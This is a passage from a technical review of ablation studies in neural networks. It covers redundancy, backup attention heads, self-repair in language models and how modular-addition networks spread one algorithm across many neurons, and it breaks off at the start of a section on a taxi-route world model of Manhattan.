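*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of changes, mainly on the 32-layer language model Llama 2 7B. Skipping, reversing or shuffling the middle layers degraded performance gradually. Replacing them all with copies of the centre layer hurt performance far more than skipping them. So the middle layers don't all compute the same function, as they would if they repeated a single refinement step.

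Another of their experiments comes close to a direct test of independence. They ran the middle layers in parallel on the same input, so that no layer could use another's output, and averaged the results. Performance again fell gradually, except on maths word problems. In one example the altered model set up the right sums but computed 42 times 3 as 142. Some of the arithmetic apparently needs layers to build on one another. Feeding the averaged result back through the same layers several times helped, and the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Sun and colleagues had tried this because some layers might contribute only after receiving what others had added. The improvement may have a simpler explanation, because averaging $M$ layers divides each contribution by $M$, and about $M$ rounds would restore its original size even if no layer depended on the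 others' output.

Removing several layers at once shows interactions, but these are also ambiguous. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) reports that removing three layers from GPT-2 Medium one at a time raised its perplexity by 5.1%, 5.4% and 6.5%. Removing all three together raised it by 22.3%, more than the 17.0% sum of the separate effects. Layers that compensate for one another would cause this, but so would layers that vote independently, because a voting network's error rate rises faster and faster as its margin shrinks.

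Garcia also shows that the choice of test can change which layers look redundant. One test copies a layer's weights into another layer's place, and the other exchanges the two layers. Removing three layers from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 48.1% when the layers were selected using the copying test and by 10.2% when they were selected using the exchange test. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two increases were about equal.

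Researchers sometimes cite the similarity between successive layer states as a sign of refinement, but adding updates to a running total produces similarity even when the updates are unrelated. If every layer added an unrelated update of equal size, the states after layers 20 and 21 would have a similarity of 20/21, or about 0.95, on the scale used in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026). Gahtan and colleagues compared sixteen language models with this baseline and found that the states were even more alike in fifteen of them, largely because updates in different layers were correlated. They warn against concluding from this that the models leave layers unused.

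### Whether later layers respond

The ensemble and refinement accounts predict different effects on the blocks that remain after a deletion. In the simple refinement model, skipping one block leaves a larger gap, so every later block makes an 11% larger update. The later updates don't change at all if the blocks are independent voters, and they change a great deal if each block needs the one before it.

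Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this response directly. They ran a prompt through the model, ran it again with one layer skipped, and computed how much each later layer's contribution changed. With $h_l$ as the state entering layer $l$ and $\bar h_l$ as the same state after the skip, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

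They took the largest value over all the words in ten maths problems so that even an occasional dependence would show up.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half substantially changed what later layers contributed, as expected if layers build on each other's results. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later contributions, although second-half layers mattered just as much for the final prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half performs mostly independent calculations. They also obtained a prediction after each layer by applying the model's final step to the state at that point. From about the middle onwards, these predictions steadily approached the final one. So the later layers are nearly independent, as the ensemble account requires, but they also meet the refinement account's requirement that all of them adjust a single probability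 distribution.

Protein models show a related pattern. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that skipping an early layer usually changes later computation more than skipping a late one, although in the ESM3 family many early layers also had little effect.

A weak response is still hard to interpret. The simple refinement model scores only 0.11 on Csordás and colleagues' measure, close to the zero of pure voting. The measure also has no sign, so it cannot show whether later layers add more in the original direction to compensate for the missing step or merely change because their input is unfamiliar. Compensation occurs in language models, and *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that predict from tabular data, counts it as support for refinement. But it would also occur if the network had a backup component that became active only when the original failed.

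## Copies made under dropout and backup heads in language models

Dropout encourages a network to make spare copies of a mechanism, and these copies can keep the start of an ablation curve flat. Morcos and colleagues worked out in 2018 how much copying dropout should produce.

### Copying just enough to survive dropout

Their argument concerned networks that memorise. Suppose a network has to store an arbitrary label for each image, and a single unit holds the label for one of them. Whenever dropout switches that unit off, the network gets the image wrong. Copying the label into a few more units prevents this, but adding copies stops helping once dropout rarely switches them all off together. The network should therefore withstand the removal of units up to the dropout rate and become fragile beyond it.

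This takes only a few copies. If ablation removes a random fraction $f$ of the units, a label with $c$ copies disappears with probability $f^c$. The table gives the smallest number of copies that keeps the share of labels lost to dropout during training at about 1%, and the share lost when ablation removes a larger fraction of units than dropout did.

| Dropout rate | Copies needed | Lost at that rate | Lost with 50% of units removed | Lost with 70% removed |
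|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.0% | 25% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.8% | 13% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.8% | 6% | 24% |

Morcos and colleagues tested the prediction on networks with two hidden layers that classified handwritten digits. They trained some on the true labels and others on random labels, at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and then removed units in random order. Accuracy on the training images barely changed until the share of missing units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels, which were about equally robust at all three dropout rates.

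The bend in the random-label curves shows roughly how much redundancy training produced, but not what the network duplicated. Suppose one network memorises 1,000 labels and stores each in four units of its own, while another of the same size computes one general answer and stores it in four units. After a fraction $f$ of the units is removed, the first network has lost a share $f^4$ of its labels, and the second has lost its only answer with probability $f^4$. Averaged over removal orders, the two curves are identical.

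Single runs would distinguish these two networks, since one loses labels a few at a time and the other fails all at once. But this works only because the copies are few and exact. The constructed network with 1,000 noisy copies of one answer declines gradually in every run.

The true-label networks hold up better under ablation, but this result is ambiguous too. It fits the view that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity. It also fits a collection of rules such as "a closed loop at the top suggests a 9", which would hold up well because each rule applies to thousands of images and several rules support each answer, whereas images with random labels can't share rules in this way.

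Batch normalisation, like dropout, changes the slope of the ablation curve. Morcos and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with it withstood the removal of units consistently better than classifiers trained without it. Their individual units responded less selectively to single classes but carried more information about the class overall. The task and architecture were otherwise the same, so the gentler slope came with a change in how the network spread information over its units.

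### Redundancy that is not exact copying

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) later measured the effect of dropout on the hidden layers themselves in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks solving multiple tasks*. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons on two tiny problems, XOR and COPY (repeating the first of two input bits). They split the information that pairs of neurons carry into parts, including redundant information, which either neuron supplies alone, and synergistic information, which is available only from both together. Dropout raised redundancy in the hidden layers on both problems.

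Dropout also made the networks more robust to neuron removal, but how much depended on the order of removal. When Proca and colleagues removed the least synergistic neurons first, networks trained with more dropout could lose more of them. With dropout, COPY networks kept working until more than half of their neurons were removed. XOR networks still failed quickly when the most synergistic neurons were removed first, since spare copies of the inputs are of little use without the neurons that combine them.

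Redundancy takes up room. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many features a layer holds by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

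$F$ is 4 when four features share the activity equally and near 1 when one feature dominates. In small networks that solved three parity problems at once (whether the number of 1s is odd), dropout lowered $F$ by up to 50% and also reduced accuracy. Bereska and colleagues, who present the result as exploratory, suggest that each feature came to occupy several neurons, which left room for fewer features. $F$ fell most in the narrowest networks, as that explanation predicts.

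Having fewer features could flatten an ablation curve without any copying. The constructed superposition network had 40 interfering features, and its error rate depended on $m/40$, where $m$ is the number of units left. With 20 interfering features, the error rate would depend on $m/20$, so the network could lose half of its units and still be as accurate as the intact 40-feature network.

Wide layers can also be redundant in a looser sense. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe to classify CIFAR-10 images using a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. The probe's accuracy was within 5% of that of a probe on the whole layer, and different random picks did about equally well. A random set of $k$ neurons also did about as well as the $k$ directions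 along which the layer's activity varied most. These results suggest that the information is spread across the whole layer rather than held by a few neurons with duplicates.

A layer's redundancy depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues computed the share of neurons they could discard while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy. For the same layer, that share was 90% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but 20% on a set of 102 kinds of flower. The share was larger when the original training included adversarial images, which carry small changes designed to cause mistakes, and smaller when they retrained the network with a narrower layer.

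Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe for every subset, so these figures aren't points on an ablation curve. A new probe can reweight the surviving neurons, but in an ablation experiment the next layer keeps the weights it learned with every neuron present, so it may fail to use information that is still there.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found redundancy in a language model while studying one small task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They examined how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", and the margin is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". The intact model's margin averaged 3.56.

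Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads that together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Three "name mover" heads do the last step by attending to the remaining name and raising its score. To check for other such heads, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three together by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, and the margin fell by only 5%.

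Other heads had taken over. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct influence on the margin after the knockout and called them backup name movers. Only four closely resemble the name movers. Two others copy both names equally, and the remaining two mostly copy the name that occurs twice. GPT-2 small was trained with dropout, and Wang and colleagues guessed that this had produced the backups, but they said the question needed more work.

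They also checked whether their 26-head circuit included everything the model could fall back on. They deleted the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the margins. Deleting random heads or whole classes of heads gave similar margins in both. A search that chose heads one at a time to widen the gap found redundancy that random deletion had mostly missed, with margins differing by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the intact margin.

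None of these deletions shows whether the model tracks who is giving what to whom or uses a shortcut. Changing the input gave better evidence. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the right answer should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The model evidently uses a rule about repetition and has backup heads for that rule's final step.

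### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested the guess about dropout on a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model that Google DeepMind had trained without any form of dropout. They used about 1,200 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted word, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is the change in the final score when later layers are free to respond. Removing a layer should lower the score by at least its direct effect, because later layers also lose an input. For most layers, the score fell by less. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this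 compensation the Hydra effect.

Compensation also came from some late blocks of neurons that lower the score of the word the model is about to predict. They lowered it less once an attention layer that promoted the word was removed. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that directly added 1 point would seem to add only about 0.3.

The Chinchilla result shows that self-repair doesn't need dropout, though dropout may still have played a part in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would act as a natural form of dropout. This could explain why any network would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in use.

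### How much of it is repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million words and word pieces from its training data and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

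Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word for the same head. In some cases the layers after the head overcompensated, and the model predicted the word better without the head.

Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup heads. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the final state by a factor proportional to the state's size. Removing a head whose output pointed the same way as the rest of the state makes the state smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets the loss of around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. In one Pythia model, even a head in the last layer showed self-repair, although no later component existed to replace it.

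Neurons that partly cancel a head's output account for another part of the apparent repair. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a score and a later neuron, responding to that head, subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the head then lowers the score by only $0.3x$, and the missing $0.7x$ looks like repair. A few such neurons often produced much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron in the last block that contributed most to the repair offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

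*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) extends this idea to self-repair in general. It argues that later components already oppose an earlier one in the intact model, in proportion to its signal, and that their opposition shrinks when the signal does, rather than that they switch on when the earlier one fails. Deleting a component cannot distinguish the two accounts, because it gives only one point on the response curve.

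So they varied the signal gradually. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the verdict. They set those neurons to values between their activity on a true statement and on its false twin, and measured how much later components contributed at each setting. If a backup switches on only when the signal is weak enough, its contribution should stay flat until that point and then rise. The measured responses were nearly linear. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the responses at intermediate settings fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads the method could reach followed the same pattern.

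This is good evidence against one shared threshold but weaker evidence against switches in general, because each point on the lines is an average over many prompts. If a component switched on at a different signal strength for each prompt, the average would also change gradually, much as averaging over removal orders turns sudden failures into a slope. Ahmad and colleagues also selected the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

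*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both kinds of response can occur in one model. It removes ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one at a time, from Pythia-410M. The contribution of the backup heads rises, while that of the "copy suppression" heads, which lower the scores of words the model is already predicting, falls towards zero. A second experiment blocks the retrieval heads' output only from selected later heads. The suppression heads then suppress less, as expected if they respond in proportion to that output. The backup heads don't become more active, so the loss of that direct input can't be what activates them.

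By the tenth removal, the suppression is almost gone. Because it can offset only a limited amount of damage, an ablation curve that depends on it should start flat and then steepen.

### Why one removal understates a component

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from the philosophy of causation to illustrate effects with more than one sufficient cause. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it. If both rocks hit together, the breakage is overdetermined, because the bottle would have broken even if one of them had not thrown. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw preempts Billy's, because the bottle is already broken when his rock gets there. His rock would have broken it if she had missed.

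Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Backups do little while the name movers work, so removing a backup from the intact model suggests that it does nothing. Removing a name mover also understates its role, because the backup compensates for most of the loss. Ablating one component at a time can find the name mover only because this compensation is incomplete.

If either of two components is enough for the right answer, the output fails only when both are removed. This is true whether both are normally active or one becomes active only when the other fails, so removal alone cannot tell these cases apart. Recording activity in the intact network can, because both components are active there in the first case (simultaneous overdetermination) and only one is in the second (preemption). According to Mueller, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination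 in a large language model as of 2024. Components that act together usually each add something to the score, so removing them one at a time can detect them.

Mueller's remedies are to remove sets of components and to switch a component on where it is normally off. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed the idea of removing sets into a method for finding backups. They prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can be identical in the intact model on three counts: their activity, the output's sensitivity to them and the effect of removing them. No score built from those three measurements can separate them. So Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already gone, and rank heads by how much the effect grows:

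$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after the main heads}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's predictions. The growth reflects every interaction between head $u$ and the removed set, so there is no need to measure each subset separately.

In one version of the indirect object identification task on GPT-2 small, removing the three name mover heads reduced the margin by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backup heads reduced it 1.9 times as much as the separate effects would predict. Independent contributions to a margin add up, so an excess of this size suggests that the heads compensate for one another.

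Under the new score, a random backup outranked a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the new score's figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general. Heads that merely oppose the main heads would tend to score below zero, because their effect shrinks once the main heads are removed.

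### Tabular models and training against redundancy

The same problems arise in transformers that predict a missing column of a table. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an example in TabICLv2, a model with two mechanisms for handling the entries within a row. Disabling either one did no harm, but disabling both reduced accuracy on a test problem to the level of always guessing the most common class. Testing only single removals would therefore have made both mechanisms look useless. In Mitra, a model with only one such mechanism, disabling it cut accuracy from 0.95 to 0.08.

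*Is One Layer Enough?* skips a layer and reads out a prediction after each later one. Performance generally recovers, except when the first layer is skipped, and the paper counts this recovery as self-repair. It also says that final performance alone can't separate repair from redundancy between layers. Reading out a prediction after each layer can't separate them either. If the layers contributed independently, skipping one would lower the running total, and the usual contributions of the later layers would then raise accuracy again. Evidence of repair would have to show that the later layers' contributions change after the skip, which is what direct effects measure.

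If training creates redundancy, a different training method might reduce it. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, trained two language models with the same six-layer design, one in the usual way and one that also had to predict the next word after every layer. Kerce added this objective to keep layers from backing one another up. Removing selected heads changed the probability of correct answers 5 to 23 times as much in the model with the added objective as in the control model.

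The largest ratio is the least reliable because it compares average changes of 1.15% and 0.05% on 50 pronoun puzzles, and both confidence intervals include zero. The capitalisation test gives stronger evidence, with losses of 11.4% and 2.1%, but it had only eight cases. A heatmap in the same paper shows those losses as 2.7% and 0.7%, and it shows the control model's heads having the larger effect on gendered pronouns. Both models are tiny and were trained on school-level text.

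Even a reliable increase in ablation effects would not show what caused it. The extra objective may have removed backup heads, or it may have given the chosen heads a larger share of the computation. Kerce measured only the change in the output, so the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Comparing the heads' direct and total effects in both models would distinguish them.

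## Modular addition as many weak votes for one algorithm

Researchers understand how some small networks do modular addition well enough to check what an ablation curve suggests against the mechanism that produced it. Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 23, 15 + 12 is 4, because 27 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. The network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and gives a score to each of the 23 possible answers.

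### Addition as rotation

Addition modulo 23 can be done on a dial with the numbers 0 to 22 spaced evenly around it. A pointer that starts at $a$ and turns $b$ marks forward lands on the answer. Totals above 22 wrap around, so 27 marks from 0 is 4. The score of a candidate answer $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the pointer and mark $c$, which is 1 if they coincide and smaller otherwise.

The method also works if each unit moves the pointer $k$ marks instead of one. The number $k$ is called the frequency. Frequencies $k$ and $23-k$ give the same cosines, so only those from 1 to 11 are distinct. An idealised network adds up all 11 comparisons:

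$$S(c) = \sum_{k=1}^{11} \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{23}$$

For the right answer, every cosine is 1, so the score is 11. For a wrong answer, the cosines for $k = 0$ to $22$ come from 23 evenly spaced points on a circle, so they add up to zero. The $k=0$ term is 1, so the other 22 terms add up to $-1$, and the 11 distinct frequencies supply half of that. Every wrong answer therefore scores $-\tfrac12$, and the margin is 11.5.

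Removing $r$ random frequencies leaves an average margin of $11.5\,(1 - r/11)$ over any given wrong answer, the same straight line that any additive margin follows. But because 23 is prime, any single frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, so accuracy stays at 100% through ten removals and drops to 1 in 23 when the last frequency is removed.

A single frequency is only just enough to pick out the right answer. With $k=1$ alone, the right answer beats its neighbours on the dial by $1 - \cos(2\pi/23)$, or 0.037. Each frequency is a complete but weak copy of the algorithm. All 11 have the same smallest margin, but over different wrong answers. For $k=5$, the wrong answers with the closest scores are 9 away from the right one, since nine steps of 5 make 45, one short of two full turns. Frequencies 1 and 5 together therefore have a smallest margin of 0.83, more than 20 times what either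 has alone.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, estimate how fast the smallest margin grows. Suppose a network uses $m$ randomly chosen frequencies for addition modulo $n$. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

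At $\rho = \tfrac12$ and $\delta \approx 0.156$ this reduces to $m > \ln n$. Four frequencies would then be enough for $n = 23$, and nine of a possible 2,499 for $n = 4{,}999$. The formula is only a rough guide, because the proof replaces the cosine with an approximation that is poor away from the cosine's peak. Still, the number of frequencies in the trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable input encoding learned all the frequencies, while those with a trainable encoding or more layers learned only a handful. Two networks that give identical answers can therefore have very different numbers of spare copies.

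### 512 neurons that are wrong on their own

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers modulo 23. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one per number, and 23 output weights, one per answer. After training, each neuron's two sets of weights both followed a cosine wave of a single frequency. The neurons covered all 11 frequencies, and within each frequency their phases (the positions of the waves' peaks) were spread evenly around the circle.

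A neuron with frequency 5 and phase 0 has its largest input and output weights at 0, 5, 9, 14 and 18. Someone who studied only this neuron would write down the rule of thumb "if the inputs are among 0, 5, 9, 14 and 18, raise the scores of those five numbers." For $5 + 9$, the rule raises the score of the right answer, 14, but it raises the score of 0 more. The neuron always raises 0 the most because the inputs only scale its fixed output pattern, so on its own it does no better than guessing. McCracken and colleagues prove more generally that such a neuron in the first layer responds only to numbers that lie close together on its own circle.

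The neurons are useful together because of a relation between their input and output phases. He and colleagues found that the output phase is twice the input phase, $\phi$, in every neuron. For their analysis they replaced the network's activation function, ReLU (which outputs a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero), with squaring. With $\omega = 2\pi k/23$, the neuron's contribution to the score of answer $c$ is then proportional to

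$$\cos^2\!\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\Big[\cos\omega(a+b-c) + 2\cos(\omega c + 2\phi) + \cos\big(\omega(a+b+c) + 4\phi\big)\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the comparison from the idealised network. It doesn't contain $\phi$, so it is the same for all neurons of one frequency. The other two terms are errors, and the larger is twice the size of the signal. But both errors depend on $\phi$, and they cancel in the sum over neurons when the phases are evenly spread. He and colleagues call this a majority vote.

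After the cancellation, the score still differs slightly from the ideal because of the factor in front of the brackets. On the same scale as before, the right answer gets 10.5 and most wrong answers get $-1$, but the answers $2a$ and $2b$ get 4.75. For $3 + 9$, 12 gets the top score, with false peaks about half as high at 6 and 18. The right answer leads these peaks by 5.75, half the ideal margin. The same factor means that a single frequency contributes almost nothing on some pairs. At $k=1$, when $a$ and $b$ are 11 apart, its contribution shrinks to 0.5% of the maximum, so the network needs other frequencies to handle those pairs reliably.

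*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network of ReLU neurons with random phases answers correctly with a probability that tends to 1 as neurons are added. Because the phases are independent, the errors are too, and they average out as in the three constructed networks.

### The same number of neurons with less variety

He and colleagues also built networks by hand, all with 128 neurons of equal strength, and varied only the frequencies and phases. They measured the cross-entropy loss, which would be 3.14 for a network that gave all 23 answers equal probability. With all 11 frequencies the loss was about $7 \times 10^{-15}$. It was $3 \times 10^{-8}$ on average with eight, 0.029 with four, 0.60 with two and 1.64 with one.

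They then kept all the frequencies but confined the phases to part of the circle. The formula above predicts that if the phases are spread evenly from 0 to $L$, a share $|\sin L|/L$ of the larger error term remains.

| Phases spread from 0 to | Larger error left over | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4\pi$ | 76% | 4.82 |
| $0.8\pi$ | 23% | 0.002 |
| $1.2\pi$ | 16% | $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| $1.6\pi$ | 19% | $3.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
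| $2\pi$ | 0% | $7.4 \times 10^{-15}$ |

The losses follow the order that the middle column predicts, including the reversal between $1.2\pi$ and $1.6\pi$. In the narrowest band, the neurons mostly err in the same direction, and the network does worse than one that gives every answer equal probability. All five networks have the same number of neurons, so the number of surviving units can't explain any of these differences.

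In another test, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but fell to about 4%, chance level, with the plain input or its cube. ReLU is half the input plus half its absolute value, and evenly spread phases cancel the first term. The answers therefore come from the absolute value, which is the same for positive and negative inputs, and any function with a strong component of that kind will work. There is no obvious reason why several hundred unrelated rules, each fitted to ReLU, would still work after the swap.

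### Removing frequencies from a trained network

Frequencies can also be ablated as components. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) removed frequencies from the input weights of a whole layer at once. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and added modulo 31, which allows 15 frequencies. They trained on 60% of the pairs and tested on the rest. The networks generalised to the test pairs only long after memorising the training pairs, a delay known as grokking. The table shows test accuracy for networks trained in the usual way, averaged over five runs, where chance is 3%. The "strongest" frequencies are those with the most weight in the layer.

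| Frequencies kept or removed | Keep strongest | Keep random | Remove strongest | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 10% | 83% | 94% |
| 4 | 57% | 21% | 44% | 83% |
| 6 | 86% | 40% | 19% | 62% |
| 8 | 97% | 58% | 6% | 44% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 2% | 27% |
| 12 | 100% | 90% | 2% | 13% |

The idealised network would score 100% in every cell. The trained network's accuracy instead declines gradually as random frequencies are removed, and it needs about eight of its strongest frequencies to stay near full accuracy. This is probably because a few frequencies leave only a small margin and the trained network's scores contain much that isn't in the ideal formula. Sager and colleagues fitted the scores with cosines of $a+b-c$, which explained only 57% of the variance, but the fitted function still classified every held-out pair correctly on its own. The remaining 43% had a correlation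 of only 0.235 between training runs, so it is unlikely to be a second algorithm that all the runs share.

### Neuron-removal curves for one algorithm

Sager and colleagues also changed how the network learned, by rescaling the gradients so that every neuron in the first layer received an equally large learning signal. Checks of the frequencies, the fitted scores and the agreement between runs pointed to the same periodic computation, but now nearly all 256 neurons took part, against the equivalent of about 154 before. They summarised each neuron-removal curve by its average accuracy between 0% and 80% of neurons removed:

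| Order of removal | Usual training | Equalised training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Largest output weights first | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The network that spreads the same computation over more neurons has the gentler curve. Sager and colleagues got the same random-removal score, 0.777, whether they equalised the learning signals or left them alone and forced the output weights to be nearly equal. Training with dropout gave 0.79 or 0.82, depending on the rate.

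They explain the effect with a simple model. If $N$ neurons contribute equally to a score and each is deleted with probability $f$, the score's standard deviation, as a share of its mean, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With half the neurons deleted, the formula gives 8% for 154 neurons and 6% for 254. It would hold equally well for 154 separate rules, as would the error formula for the constructed networks.

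Counting the neurons a network needs doesn't reveal its algorithm either. Sager and colleagues took networks 2,048 neurons wide, repeatedly removed the neuron that did the least harm when removed, and counted those left when test accuracy was about to fall below 95%. They found 73 on average after usual training and 171 after equalised training. A variant that multiplied each neuron's input by a trainable factor needed only 18.

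Someone with only these measurements could reasonably conclude that the network is a collection of unreliable rules. Single neurons are close to useless, removing one does little, and accuracy declines gradually as more are removed. Some groups look dispensable too. In a network that added modulo 91, McCracken and colleagues deleted all the neurons in a group of four that shared related frequencies, and accuracy barely changed.

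### Reading the algorithm from the weights

A discrete Fourier transform rewrites a neuron's 23 input weights as a sum of waves, and the spectrum shows how strong each wave is. In He and colleagues' network, one wave stood out in every neuron, so each neuron's 46 weights reduced to a frequency, two strengths and a phase. Independent rules could conceivably be periodic too, but they would less easily explain why the output phase is twice the input phase. This doubling makes $\phi$ drop out of the signal term. With any other relation, neurons of the same frequency would favour different answers. Each neuron therefore has the output phase that the shared calculation requires, and the even spread of phases across neurons produces the cancellation. Neither pattern is visible in the effect of deleting neurons.

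Trained neurons don't always settle on a single frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, constructs a case in which a single ReLU neuron, trained on the full addition table without a penalty on large weights, doesn't do so. In Sager and colleagues' usual networks, the strongest frequency held on average only two thirds of the Fourier power in a neuron's input weights. Equalised training raised that to 88%. However, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds one frequency per neuron, and nearly equal numbers of neurons per frequency, in networks trained on a generalised version of modular addition.

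Even with the right transform, a good fit may not show which version of the algorithm a network uses. In the "pizza" variant, each frequency's score also depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$, much as in He and colleagues' formula. The plain rotation formula still explained 81% of the variance in artificial scores that Sager and colleagues generated from this variant. To rule the variant out for their networks, they needed another statistic, which measures how much the right answer's score changes with $a-b$. McCracken and colleagues argue that the variants all implement one more abstract algorithm, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of nearby candidates and the sum picks out the one they share. On that view, whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how abstractly one describes them.

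### What depends on knowing the solution

The Fourier transform suits this task because adding 1 to an input rotates each circle by a fixed angle, which makes waves the natural coordinates for the weights. Nobody has equivalent coordinates for predicting the next word. Language models may do some arithmetic in a similar way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that account for most of that layer's work on addition. But most of what language models do has no formula to compare the weights with. Modular addition also has few enough inputs to test all of them, which would reveal any rule that works only on some pairs.

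The idea that each frequency is a complete copy depends on the modulus being prime. With a modulus of 66, a pointer that moves 11 marks per unit has only six positions, so it gives only the remainder of the answer after division by 6. A pointer that moves six marks gives the remainder after division by 11. The two remainders together determine the answer. A network with just these two frequencies would still run a single algorithm, but removing either would leave several equally good candidates for the answer, and accuracy would collapse at once. McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained with this modulus tend to learn frequencies that share a factor with it, although they usually learn others as well.

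Knowing the algorithm still isn't enough to predict the whole neuron-removal curve. McCracken and colleagues can estimate how many frequencies a network needs, but they have no useful lower bound on how many neurons each frequency needs, so they can't calculate how many neurons a network could lose before losing a frequency.

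## A map of Manhattan stored in superposition

Navigating a city has no formula like the one for modular addition, but researchers still know the complete correct world model, which is the street map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and concluded from their behaviour that none had recovered the map. Two years later, another group examined the activations of one of those networks and found an accurate map inside it.

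### Predicting a taxi's next turn

Each training example gives an origin, a destination and the turns of one ride as compass directions, such as N, NW or E, followed by an end marker. The network predicts the next item and never receives coordinates or street names. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments.

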